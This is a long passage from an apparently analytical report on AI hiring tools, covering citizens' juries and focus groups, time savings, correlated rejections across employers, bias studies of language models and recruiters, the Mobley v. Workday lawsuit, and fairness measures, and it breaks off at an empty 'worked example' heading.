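Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, argue that jurors in every citizens' jury, including their own, can weigh only the evidence they are given. In their jury, two of the three authors were the expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator. They still value the method because jurors listen to one another and arrive at a shared view, which separate interviews can't produce. But they think that witnesses and facilitators inevitably influence the jurors' conclusions.

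The hiring case supports them. Jurors who favoured the tools cited the lawyer's examples about mood and timing. He also helped the jury accept that too much openness lets applicants game a system. When jurors doubted that software could appreciate creativity, an expert from the ICO assured them that AI could find patterns associated with the best employees. That was optimistic, given that six years later the government's guide for employers described most CV screening tools as keyword searches. Neither a rejected applicant nor a recruiter presented the case.

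The RSA also told the jurors that fully automated decisions were rare. That may have been true in 2018, but the ICO later found employers who were probably making them without realising it. Jurors who knew this might have spent less time on how software should support a manager and more on how to prove that the manager plays a real part in the decision.

Sponsors also have influence, mainly through the question participants are asked. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, found that ordinary citizens can produce detailed proposals even on highly technical subjects. But the researchers warn that the institutions commissioning these events have a lot of room to set the agenda, and that a narrow one can turn the exercise into "participation-washing", a way to make a decision already taken look legitimate. According to the RSA, DeepMind played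 no part in designing or running the jury, and nothing in the hiring discussion appears to favour the company. Still, people asked what conditions should apply tend to answer with conditions, and "yes, with safeguards" is an answer that suits an AI company.

This answer also suits the ICO. In its 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO writes that it supports innovation in these tools, and one of its stated aims is to build public trust and so increase their "safe adoption". But the focus groups completely rejected full automation, which a promoter of the technology would not have wanted, so the sponsor's views are unlikely to have decided the result.

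Hintz and colleagues also raise the problem of whether to invite a cross-section of the public or the people most affected. A cross-section represents society better, but it includes few people from any one minority, and they can easily go unheard. The RSA recognised this and held separate workshops with young people from ethnic minorities on facial recognition, but not on hiring. Revealing Reality's sample is stronger on this point because half its places were for marginalised groups, although two hours gave participants much less time to learn.

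### A youth jury in 2026

Young people in Ireland have since asked for several of the same safeguards as the RSA jury. The National Youth Council of Ireland ran six juries of eight people each, chosen by lottery within demographic quotas, and one discussed AI and jobs. *Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026) reports that that jury's members thought AI recruitment could be unfair or biased, and described friends who felt deflated after software rejected them. They also noticed that many applicants now write their applications with AI, so at some stages one AI is just processing another's output.

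The jurors wanted recruiters to disclose when and how they use AI at each stage, and to explain a decision to any applicant who asks. They also wanted applicants to be able to refuse the use of their data for training AI. If something goes wrong, they thought both the employer and the maker of the tool should be held responsible. This demand goes further than the RSA jury's, and it would stop each company from blaming the other. The jurors did not ask for a ban or insist that a person make every decision.

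This jury deserves less weight than the RSA's. It did most of its work in a single day, and the council employee who facilitated it also gave its presentation, whereas other juries in the series heard outside experts. Across all six juries, 33 of the 48 members were 17 or younger, so many of them probably knew these tools more from other people's stories than from applying for jobs themselves. The two juries' agreement on disclosure and explanation still deserves some weight, because the jurors came from different countries and generations and met eight years apart.

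### Weighing consequences and following rules

People who agree that "a person should decide" may have different reasons. Some weigh benefits and drawbacks, such as how many hours the software saves, how many good candidates it misses and whether it discriminates less than a manager would. Others apply a rule, for example that nobody should be turned down for a job unless a person has considered them.

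Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, while the company's recruiters wrongly reject 15% (these figures are invented). Someone who weighs consequences will lean towards the tool if it is no worse in other ways, and will change sides if a new study reverses the numbers. Someone who believes a person should read every application will object to the tool however accurate it becomes, and would need a process in which somebody actually reads each one.

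It can be hard to tell from a single remark whether someone objects to AI hiring on principle or because of its consequences. One RSA juror would not let automated systems make final decisions, which sounds like a principle, but added that if they were 100% accurate, "sure, let them decide". That is an argument about consequences, with a very high threshold for accuracy. The entry-level job seeker who wanted a human involved so that disabled applicants could get adjustments was also thinking about results. The graduate who said that half of recruitment "is actually human interaction" seems to have been describing what recruitment ought to be, but also doubted that AI could pick up on how a candidate talks.

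Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, measured how these styles of reasoning relate to acceptance. They asked 197 people whether someone should develop various AI systems, why, and what would change their minds. Half the participants judged AI in five professional roles, and the other half five health and diet tools. They used a language model to label the written reasons, after checking its labels against those people had agreed on for 100 answers.

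None of the ten cases was about hiring, so the results apply to hiring only by analogy. Support for the professional roles ranged from about 83% for an IT support specialist to about 38% for a primary school teacher. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher, appearing in 30% of answers, while 91% of answers about IT support weighed costs and benefits. Other things being equal, support across all the cases was about 24 percentage points lower when people gave a rule-based reason and about 17 points higher when they gave a cost-benefit reason. People who gave rule-based reasons were also more confident in their judgement.

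The rules people cite are mostly against AI, but thinking in rules may not be what makes them reject it. Someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI teacher may cite a rule to justify the feeling. Rules can also favour software, and some of Revealing Reality's participants liked automation because it would treat every applicant by the same standard. Mun and colleagues suggest that few accepted rules in favour of AI exist yet, which might explain the imbalance.

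The case most like hiring was an AI that interviews people to decide whether they qualify for government programmes. Fairness came up in 74% of the answers about this case, more than for any other. One participant supported the AI because it might be less biased. Another would accept it only for reading and screening applications, not for making decisions, and most of the job seekers and the RSA jury took much the same view as this second participant.

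### Does discussion change minds?

Discussion clearly helps people say what they would accept and why, but it is much less clear whether it makes them more or less favourable to AI hiring. In the focus groups, participants began with no strong feelings about ADM and ended up rejecting its most extreme form, but a view on ADM in general and a view on its most extreme form answer different questions. Pew's respondents, without any discussion, also objected far more to AI making the final decision than to AI reviewing applications, so people seem to make that distinction already.

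The participants who at first thought software was fairer than managers all ended up rejecting full automation. They may have changed their minds as they heard more, or they may never have imagined a process without people. Revealing Reality did not report individual answers from before and after the discussion, so both explanations are possible.

Most adults in the RSA's April 2018 poll opposed automated decisions in recruitment. A jury that began work a few weeks later listed conditions for their use instead of rejecting them. This difference doesn't show that discussion changed people's minds, because the poll asked whether people were for or against, while the jury had to say when the systems would be appropriate. The RSA does think the process calmed some of the more alarmist fears. Jurors tried the voice assistant Siri and read a chapter of *Harry Potter* written with a predictive keyboard,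 and some were reassured by how badly AI did at even a narrow task. Today's systems are so much more capable that the same exercise might now have the opposite effect. One juror said the group's opinions had converged, while another left with more questions and more uncertainty than before.

Researchers can track this kind of change even with a small jury. Kennedy and colleagues gave each of their 12 jurors a number and had them write down their feelings at set points during the day, so each person could be followed from start to finish. A stronger test needs a larger sample and a comparison group that does not deliberate, to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

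The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used that design in October 2025. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, which cover the workplace, healthcare and housing. Such a deliberation can measure whether discussion changes support for regulating this software. To learn whether discussion also makes people more willing to let employers use AI to hire, researchers would have to ask participants and the control groups about that before and after the deliberation.

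## Who gains from faster screening, and who bears the cost?

AI hiring tools save time mostly for employers. Some applicants gain too, but applicants do much of the work, and a wrong rejection harms them far more than it harms the employer.

### The case for letting software read everything

One advertisement for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applicants in an experiment that Aka, Palikot and colleagues describe in *Better Together* (2025). A recruiter who spent one minute on each would need 575 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The researchers treat it as standard for recruiters to look at 200 applications at a time and stop once they have filled the interview slots. Most applicants to such a job would therefore get no human attention even if the employer used no AI. The fair comparison for a tool that overlooks good people is this routine, rather than a recruiter who reads every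 file carefully.

The researchers sent 25,536 of the applicants to a 30 to 40-minute interview with an AI, which produced a report for the recruiter. The other 8,957 went straight to a recruiter, who saw their CVs and a keyword score. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and a manager interviewed them without knowing which group they came from. Of the 35 who had done the AI interview, 19 passed, compared with 12 of the others. Chance could explain a gap of seven people, but a second experiment found a difference in the same direction. Every candidate in that experiment had done the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. Recruiters who saw them had 46% of their candidates pass, against 29% for recruiters who saw only CVs and keyword scores.

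Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the platform that runs these interviews. Passing an interview also isn't the same as doing a job well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises better evidence on that from a larger field experiment with AI-led interviews, in which offers, job starts and short-term retention all rose while people still made the final decisions.

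Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interviews cut recruiters' work on the junior post from about 160 hours to 82, saving about $4,300. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), written by the developers of another screening system, also puts the time saved at about half, with 1.70 hours per suitable candidate against 3.33 for an expert recruiter. Its cost estimate, $2.29 against $50, is less believable than the halving of recruiters' time, because the lower figure covers only the system's processing and almost certainly leaves out pay for the 1.70 hours.

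### What reaches applicants

Job seekers in the ICO's focus groups mostly saw speed as a benefit to employers, and accounts of the micro1 experiment support that view. About 6,400 applicants spent some 40 minutes each on the AI interview, while those in the other group spent a few minutes uploading a CV. For every hour recruiters saved, applicants put in roughly 53. Three-quarters of the people invited never completed the interview, and recruiters picked none of them, although they could have.

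The AI interview did help some applicants, namely those with thin CVs. When the researchers ranked candidates by interview instead of by CV, those who rose furthest had 2.7 years' experience on average, compared with 5.6 among those who fell furthest. A capable beginner benefits from being considered at all. But the shortlist had 35 places either way, so each beginner who got one displaced somebody with a better CV. That may well be fairer, but it doesn't make applicants as a group better off.

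A better shortlist can still leave out many good people. The platform's own threshold passed 287 candidates, but the shortlist had only 35, so at least 252 people who met the standard did not reach the manager. Employers see an improvement in the quality of the shortlist, but applicants care about how often good candidates are rejected, which neither experiment measured. Employers have little reason to measure it, because a company that turns down a good candidate and hires another nearly as good loses almost nothing and never finds out.

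Employers could give faster answers at little cost, but many applicants aren't getting them. In a 2026 survey by the job board iHire, covered in Tilo's *Fraud hits employer-jobseeker trust in hiring, report finds* (2026), 57.5% of job seekers were frustrated at not knowing whether they would hear back. Only 24.2% of employers used AI in recruiting, and 31.2% of those, or about 8% of all employers, seem to have used it to send messages automatically. A quick automated rejection would end the wait, but applicants would still feel ignored. Most of the 2,832 job seekers in another survey had been rejected without a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026).

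Feedback is the benefit employers could most easily share. The micro1 system already grades each candidate on every required skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", but it writes the report for the recruiter. Sending applicants their own grades would cost almost nothing and give them something in return for their 40 minutes. The RSA's jurors hoped for this kind of feedback in 2018.

### More applications, more filters, less trust

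People who rarely get replies have good reason to send more applications, and AI makes each one quick to write but less informative to employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers could no longer assume that a tailored letter had taken effort, so they relied more on work histories, which puts people without one at a disadvantage.

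*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same platform to simulate a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect is probably smaller for permanent jobs than for freelance contracts, because employers usually interview people for permanent jobs as well.

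Employers therefore want evidence that is harder to fake. In the experiment by Aka and colleagues, 21% of those who finished the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which they showed no ability. An outside developer who checked 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the software's ratings. An interview takes effort that a generated letter doesn't, so it restores some of the lost information, but it also takes up applicants' time.

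Employers and job seekers now suspect each other. A 2026 survey by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, found that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). Employers were guessing, so the figure doesn't measure how many people they wrongly rejected, but it suggests that an honest applicant can now lose out because their application seems AI-generated. Among iHire's job seekers, 41.2% had come across a fake or scam job in the past year, and 44.3% took a negative view of employers' growing use of AI. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) shows a double standard, since 82% of employers are wary of candidates who use AI too.

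It is less certain that employers respond by automating further. O'Bannon's 87% can't safely be compared with iHire's 24.2%, which was down from 25.9% a year earlier. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in a Greenhouse survey had added an extra human interview. That slows hiring, which uses up some of the time the software saved, and it doesn't help applicants whom a filter has already removed.

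### When many employers use the same screen

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified woman applies to all ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same screen, the chance is one in five.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants, for a total of 2,000 wrong rejections. If their mistakes are independent, each applicant gets two wrong rejections on average, and almost everyone passes at least one screen. If all ten use an identical screen, every employer rejects the same 200 people. Each employer's error rate is 20% either way, so none could detect the difference by checking its own tool. Only someone who can compare results across employers, such as a regulator or the vendor, can find the people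 rejected by all of them.

Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar software "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) described the concern using hiring as its example, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested it on real decisions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a vendor whose software judges people by how they play online games. Pymetrics advised against an average of 41.8% of applicants for each position, and employers typically rejected those people without further review.

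Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software advised against about 20 (4%) every time, which is more than chance predicts. That is a small group, but the excess appeared at every number of applications. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored the game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year.

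The researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least favoured person was recommended by 52 of them. But people don't apply everywhere, so the researchers also simulated applications only to jobs that similar applicants had tried for. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The researchers also analysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study fitted the pattern of independent decisions, although some of those companies probably used software too.

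Applicants rejected by one employer's AI may be rejected by others too, even if the employers buy from different vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models from five companies rate CVs against job descriptions. The models tended to make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate ones. In a simulated market of 20 firms using varied models, where each firm interviewed its top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere.

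| | If decisions were independent | Result | If all used one identical screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applications screened by pymetrics | about 0.1% | 4% | about 42% |
| Twenty simulated firms using varied language models | 0.3% | about 20% | 75% |

*Share of applicants rejected everywhere. The right-hand column and the 0.3% follow from the rejection rates; the 0.1% comes from the pymetrics simulation.*

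Real tools thus fall between independent decisions and a single shared screen. They are much closer to independence, but they still reject people everywhere at least 40 times as often as independent decisions would. That figure includes correct rejections, since even a perfect tool would reject an unsuitable applicant every time. Neither study could determine how many of the people rejected everywhere were qualified.

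The way a tool poses the question also affects how often different models' mistakes coincide. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when the best models had to choose between candidates, their mistakes coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could decline to choose, their mistakes coincided less often than expected by chance.

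Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the fear of exclusion is overdone. If ten employers have ten jobs to fill, ten people will get them however the employers choose, so a shared tool changes who is left out but not how many. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who got jobs liked them better when firms shared a model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random. A shared model would therefore make flooding employers with applications much less rewarding.

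Hedden and Raghavan are right about the totals, but a count of jobs at one moment leaves out how long people stay unemployed. Someone who is unlucky this month has decent odds the next if employers err independently, but a shared screen can keep rejecting the same person, and long unemployment does more damage than a short spell. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that using several different assessments can reveal talent that any one would miss. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) had already shown mathematically that employers who share an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate for each of them individually. So employers may be worse off too.

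### Junior jobs and senior jobs

Many people would let software sift applicants for junior jobs but want a person to judge applicants for senior ones. A mid-career participant in the ICO's groups held this view, reasoning that plenty of good junior applicants would remain even if the software rejected a few.

Aka and colleagues offer a better argument for the same conclusion. They tested how well CV data and basic facts about the job predicted which of 4,372 past candidates would pass the final interview, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI interview raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. So the platform could judge junior candidates with the AI interview about as well as it could judge others without it. The data cover only people whom recruiters had already put forward, mostly on one vendor's terms, so the gap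 may differ elsewhere.

That is a reason to give juniors a better test, but it doesn't follow that people should spend less time on their applications. The focus group participant counted only the employer's loss, which is small when the next candidate is nearly as good. The rejected junior's loss is no smaller, and may include a first step into a career. Juniors are also more exposed to the other problems, because they encounter these tools most often and have the least to show when employers rely on work histories instead.

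Employers with little time to review candidates could spend it on those the software is unsure about, instead of allocating it by seniority. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used hiring platform by hiding random details of candidates' profiles and scoring them again. With 1,000 candidates and 50 places on the recruiter's screen, most candidates' possible ranks overlapped so much that the software could not really tell them apart. For one business development job, the original list and the list that allowed for this uncertainty had no names in common. The researchers propose showing recruiters a second list of the people the software is least sure about, for closer human review. One of the 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers who heard the idea warned that recruiters might read the software's uncertainty as a flaw in the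 candidate.

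## Do people expect AI to be less biased than recruiters, and are they right?

Many people expect software to be less prejudiced than a recruiter, especially if they think the recruiter might be prejudiced against them. They may be right about a particular tool and recruiter, but the evidence doesn't show that software is less prejudiced in general. Field experiments show that employers discriminate, and tests of language models show that software can too, but few studies compare a tool with the recruiters whose work it takes over.

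### Two beliefs that can both be true

People usually argue for hiring software because it can ignore a face, an accent or an age, and against it because it learns from past hiring and so repeats old prejudice. The RSA's jurors and job seekers in the ICO's focus groups made both arguments.

Someone can correctly believe that an AI hiring tool is both consistent and biased. Suppose a tool deducts ten points for any gap of more than six months in a CV. It applies the same rule to everyone and has no data on who is a mother, but it will mark down more women than men because women more often take time out to raise children.

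Seven studies in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) found that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans, because they think of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found the same belief both in the general population and among members of stigmatised groups. But being accurate and unemotional doesn't help if the standard itself is unfair. A program that accurately predicts whom a prejudiced manager would have hired will reproduce the manager's prejudice.

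People can think software is less prejudiced than recruiters and still not want employers to use it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies. In one, 458 Americans read about a technology company where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist screened CVs. Those who read about the algorithm rated the screening less acceptable (57 against 73 on a scale from 0 to 100). Both groups then learned that the screener had systematically given women lower ratings, and the group that read about the algorithm thought the screener less prejudiced (62 against 69). This may help explain why so many people in polls expect AI to treat applicants equally but oppose its use.

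### When applicants prefer the algorithm

Whether people prefer to be evaluated by a human or an algorithm depends partly on who the human is. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, offered unemployed Americans a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work above those of another participant. Participants chose either an algorithm or a human as their evaluator, with the human randomly described as a man or a woman. A second experiment asked people to imagine applying for their dream job at a company that offered the same choice.

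| Share choosing the algorithm | When the human was a man | When the human was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women, bonus task (76 people) | 66% | 39% |
| Men, bonus task (42) | 60% | 71% |
| Women, imagined job (164) | 46% | 25% |
| Men, imagined job (226) | 26% | 36% |

Women were much more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. Men were also more likely to choose it when the alternative was a woman, but their differences were smaller and could be due to chance. In the imagined job application, the effect was larger for women than for men, but that gap could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that women react more strongly. A third experiment, about promotion within a company, linked women's preference to seeing the algorithm as more objective than the human.

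The result for the imagined job warrants some caution. In the first round, 44% of women chose the algorithm over a man and 31% chose it over a woman, a gap that chance could explain. Pethig and Kroenung then recruited 200 more participants, and the gap became statistically significant. Adding data after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely. But the gap was just as clear when they included the many women who had failed a comprehension question, and the bonus task had already produced a similar gap.

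Even when the human was a man, 54% of women preferred him to the algorithm for their dream job. Fear of prejudice therefore makes software more attractive to women, but not enough for most to choose it. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research consistent with this, in which women viewed hiring algorithms more negatively than men did. The two findings are compatible because women who dislike these tools in general can still prefer one to a particular man.

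An employer that gives interview software a human face to make it friendlier may lose some of software's appeal as a less biased judge than a recruiter. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people talked to a lifelike AI interviewer whose apparent race and sex either matched their own or did not, and all of them then received the same rejection. They suspected more ethnic bias when the interviewer's race differed from theirs, although its appearance had no effect on the outcome.

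### Less anger when software discriminates

People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In the main test by Bigman and colleagues, 770 Americans read that a company hired almost no women because its first-stage screener had marked them down. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the screener was an algorithm and 73 when it was a human. Participants saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings, which statistically accounted for the difference. The researchers had enlarged this sample after the first 240 participants gave an unclear result, but five more experiments found the same effect, though the difference was smaller in one with 1,503 people in Britain.

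Technical knowledge doesn't seem to remove this leniency. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap in outrage. They may have been quicker to attribute the result to data, but that can't be confirmed from this study, which also relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

Studies in China have had similar results. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) found in six experiments that people wanted to punish discrimination less when an algorithm was responsible. *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that people had weaker moral reactions to discrimination based on education, age or sex when it came from AI rather than a person. For sex discrimination, the average reaction was 4.5 for AI and 5.3 for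 a person.

The leniency may not extend to the employer. When Bigman and colleagues asked about anger at the company, people who had read about the algorithm were angrier than those who had read about the human, even before they heard of any discrimination. Hearing of it increased their anger by less, and the two groups ended up about equally angry. In another of the studies, though, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that trusting algorithms to treat people equally made people less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. A rejected applicant who assumes that software can't be prejudiced has less reason to complain, so bias in a tool may last longer than the same bias in a manager.

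People can react differently to biased software when they learn how the bias arose. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, told 366 Black Americans about a hospital group whose facial recognition system had made mistakes when admitting new doctors to its buildings. When the mistakes harmed Black doctors, participants' willingness to recommend the hospitals averaged 3.2 out of 7 if they learned that the training data was unrepresentative, and 4.0 if they didn't. In a separate hiring scenario with 191 women, participants thought worse of a company whose software disadvantaged women than of one whose software favoured them. Neither experiment included a biased human for comparison, so neither contradicts the findings on outrage. But they suggest that people excuse software partly because they don't know how it came to discriminate.

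### How bias gets into a tool

Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, describe several ways human bias can reach a hiring model. The most familiar is through training data. If a company's past recruits were mostly men, a model that looks for similar people will tend to favour men. If managers labelled past candidates as good or bad, the model also learns from any prejudice in their labels.

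**The definition of a good hire** can cause bias even when the records are accurate. An employer might reasonably want people who stay, and train a model to predict how long each applicant would. If women have left sooner than men, the model will score women lower. They may have left because the company rarely promoted them, in which case women applying now get lower scores because of the employer's earlier failings.

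A hiring tool can still be biased after names and sex are removed from the data, because other details can stand in for personal traits. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, for example, and a graduation year for age. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental CV tool after it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon said it had never used the tool to evaluate applicants.

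The **details a tool relies on** can also be too crude. A model may weigh the university someone attended heavily. If few people from a minority went to the universities it favours, it will underrate capable people who studied elsewhere.

For some applicants, the test itself is a barrier. Someone with a tremor may score badly on the mouse-clicking balloon game described earlier, for reasons unrelated to the trait being tested. Better training data may not help, because the score is misleading. The employer needs to offer another test or an adjustment. Video assessments raise a similar problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites studies in which a headscarf or an object in the background changed a person's personality score. It also notes that there is little research on bias against disabled people.

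Programmers can leave personal characteristics out of hiring software, but that isn't enough to prevent bias, so people who believe that software ignores these characteristics are only partly right. People who believe that software always copies past prejudice also go too far. A yes/no question about a driving licence doesn't rely on past hiring data, and developers can test a model and correct it before anyone uses it.

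### What tests of software and employers have found

Researchers usually look for bias by sending in near-identical CVs under different names. In an early test of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three text-matching models built on Mistral 7B to rank CVs against job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and women's names in 11%. These figures count how often a bias appeared, so we can't tell much from them about how many applicants would have lost an interview.

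Later tests had more mixed results. An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied details. The models tended to give women higher scores and Black men lower scores than similar candidates. The researchers estimated that this would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details such as the company's name and a description of its culture. Models that had seemed unbiased in simpler tests, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%.

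The direction of AI's bias varies with the model and even with the wording around the CV, so the belief that it will always favour white men is too simple. For the same reason, a test that finds no bias is weak evidence that a tool is unbiased in use. Developers have also replaced the tested models with newer ones, so the results are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for judging tools on sale in late 2026. The tests also don't cover everything applicants consider unfair. In a study of complaints on r/jobs, a large online forum for job seekers, He and colleagues found that people objected to discrimination over many personal attributes that the law doesn't protect.

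Tests of commercial products would be more informative, but outsiders seldom get the access they need to run them. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that independent audits are rare and that little independent evidence supports vendors' claims that their products reduce bias.

Evidence of discrimination by employers is stronger because researchers can send them fictitious applications without asking permission. In the best-known American experiment (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), CVs with typically white names received 50% more replies than equivalent CVs with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent the 83,000 applications mentioned earlier and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

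The similarity between those 2.1 points and the one to three points for language models doesn't show that recruiters and models are equally biased. The language-model figure comes from a simulated cut-off, and the 2.1 points don't measure human prejudice alone, since some of the companies probably used software too.

Some companies discriminate more than others, so whether software would be less biased than recruiters depends on the employer. An average tool might reduce bias at one of the most discriminatory companies but increase it at a company whose recruiters treat Black and white applicants alike. A biased tool can also do more damage than a biased recruiter, because one recruiter handles hundreds of applications while a popular product may handle millions. But the product's maker can correct it for every customer at once, which isn't possible with prejudice among thousands of recruiters.

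Having a person check the software's recommendations may not remove the bias. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people who received them. The software and the person who checks its recommendations therefore need to be tested together.

### Who is responsible for a biased tool?

An employer is plainly responsible when its own managers discriminate. Responsibility is harder to trace when the employer buys a hiring tool from a vendor, which may have built it on another company's language model and added a CV reader from somewhere else.

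If the CV reader drops a line explaining a year of parental leave, the ranking model may deduct a few points for an unexplained gap, which could put the applicant just below the employer's pass mark. The CV reader's maker can show that the software extracts most facts correctly, the vendor can show that its ranking model treats men and women with the same gap alike, and the employer can point out that its pass mark applies to everyone. Each company may believe that its part is fair, while the whole system rejects mothers who could do the job.

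Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies involved cooperated, no single one would know enough to check the whole system. The employer usually can't inspect the model, and the vendor knows little about who applies to each customer or how that customer uses the scores. A tool that passed a check may also behave differently after an update. They conclude that someone should test the complete system in use, and that vendors should tell employers how they have tried to make their tools fair.

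An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns how far a vendor can be liable. Workday sells recruitment software to many large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

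In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers handed the task of rejecting applicants to Workday's software, Workday could be liable for how the software did it. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. That is hard for an individual applicant like Mobley to show, because a hundred rejections look much the same whether they come from a biased tool, biased recruiters or strong competition.

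### Compared with what?

An employer that finds bias in its hiring tool has good reason to fix it, but to decide whether to go back to recruiters, it needs to know how its previous hiring process treated the same kinds of applicants. Few employers have this information. A tool gives every candidate a score that someone can analyse later, while recruiters often leave no record of why they rejected a CV or whether they opened it.

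American regulators usually test for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, under which an employer must justify a selection process if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. In an example from Mujtaba and Mahapatra, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The process fails the test because the Black applicants' success rate is only half the white applicants' rate.

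Now suppose a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of equally qualified women. The ratio is 75%, so it fails the test too. If the company's recruiters used to pass 40% of men and 24% of women, bringing them back would be worse for women. If they used to pass 38% of each, the company should stop using the tool until the vendor has fixed it. An audit of the tool alone would show 75% in both cases.

An employer could measure the difference in bias before switching by giving its recruiters and the AI tool the same sample of old applications, with the names changed at random. The recruiters should work under the same time pressure as when they judge real applicants.

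## Which kind of equal treatment do people prefer when the kinds conflict?

In the few studies on this question, most people want hiring software to treat similar applicants alike, regardless of group. They disagree much more about whether it should shortlist the same share of every group, or favour groups that employers have discriminated against. Employers often have to choose, because no realistic screen can treat groups equally in every sense when one group of applicants has a larger share of qualified people than another.

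### Four measures of equality

The four-fifths rule compares the share of each group that gets through, but does not account for how many of those people could do the job. Computer scientists have proposed several measures that do. To apply any of the four below, an employer calculates it for each group and checks whether the results match.

| What should be equal | How to calculate it for each group | Technical name |
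|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | People shortlisted ÷ all applicants | Demographic parity |
| Chances for the qualified | Qualified people shortlisted ÷ all qualified applicants | Equal opportunity |
| False-positive rates | Unqualified people shortlisted ÷ all unqualified applicants | Predictive equality |
| Reliability of a positive result | Qualified people shortlisted ÷ everyone shortlisted | Predictive parity |

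The share of qualified applicants that a screen shortlists determines the share it wrongly rejects. If it shortlists 80% of them, it wrongly rejects the other 20%.

### A worked example

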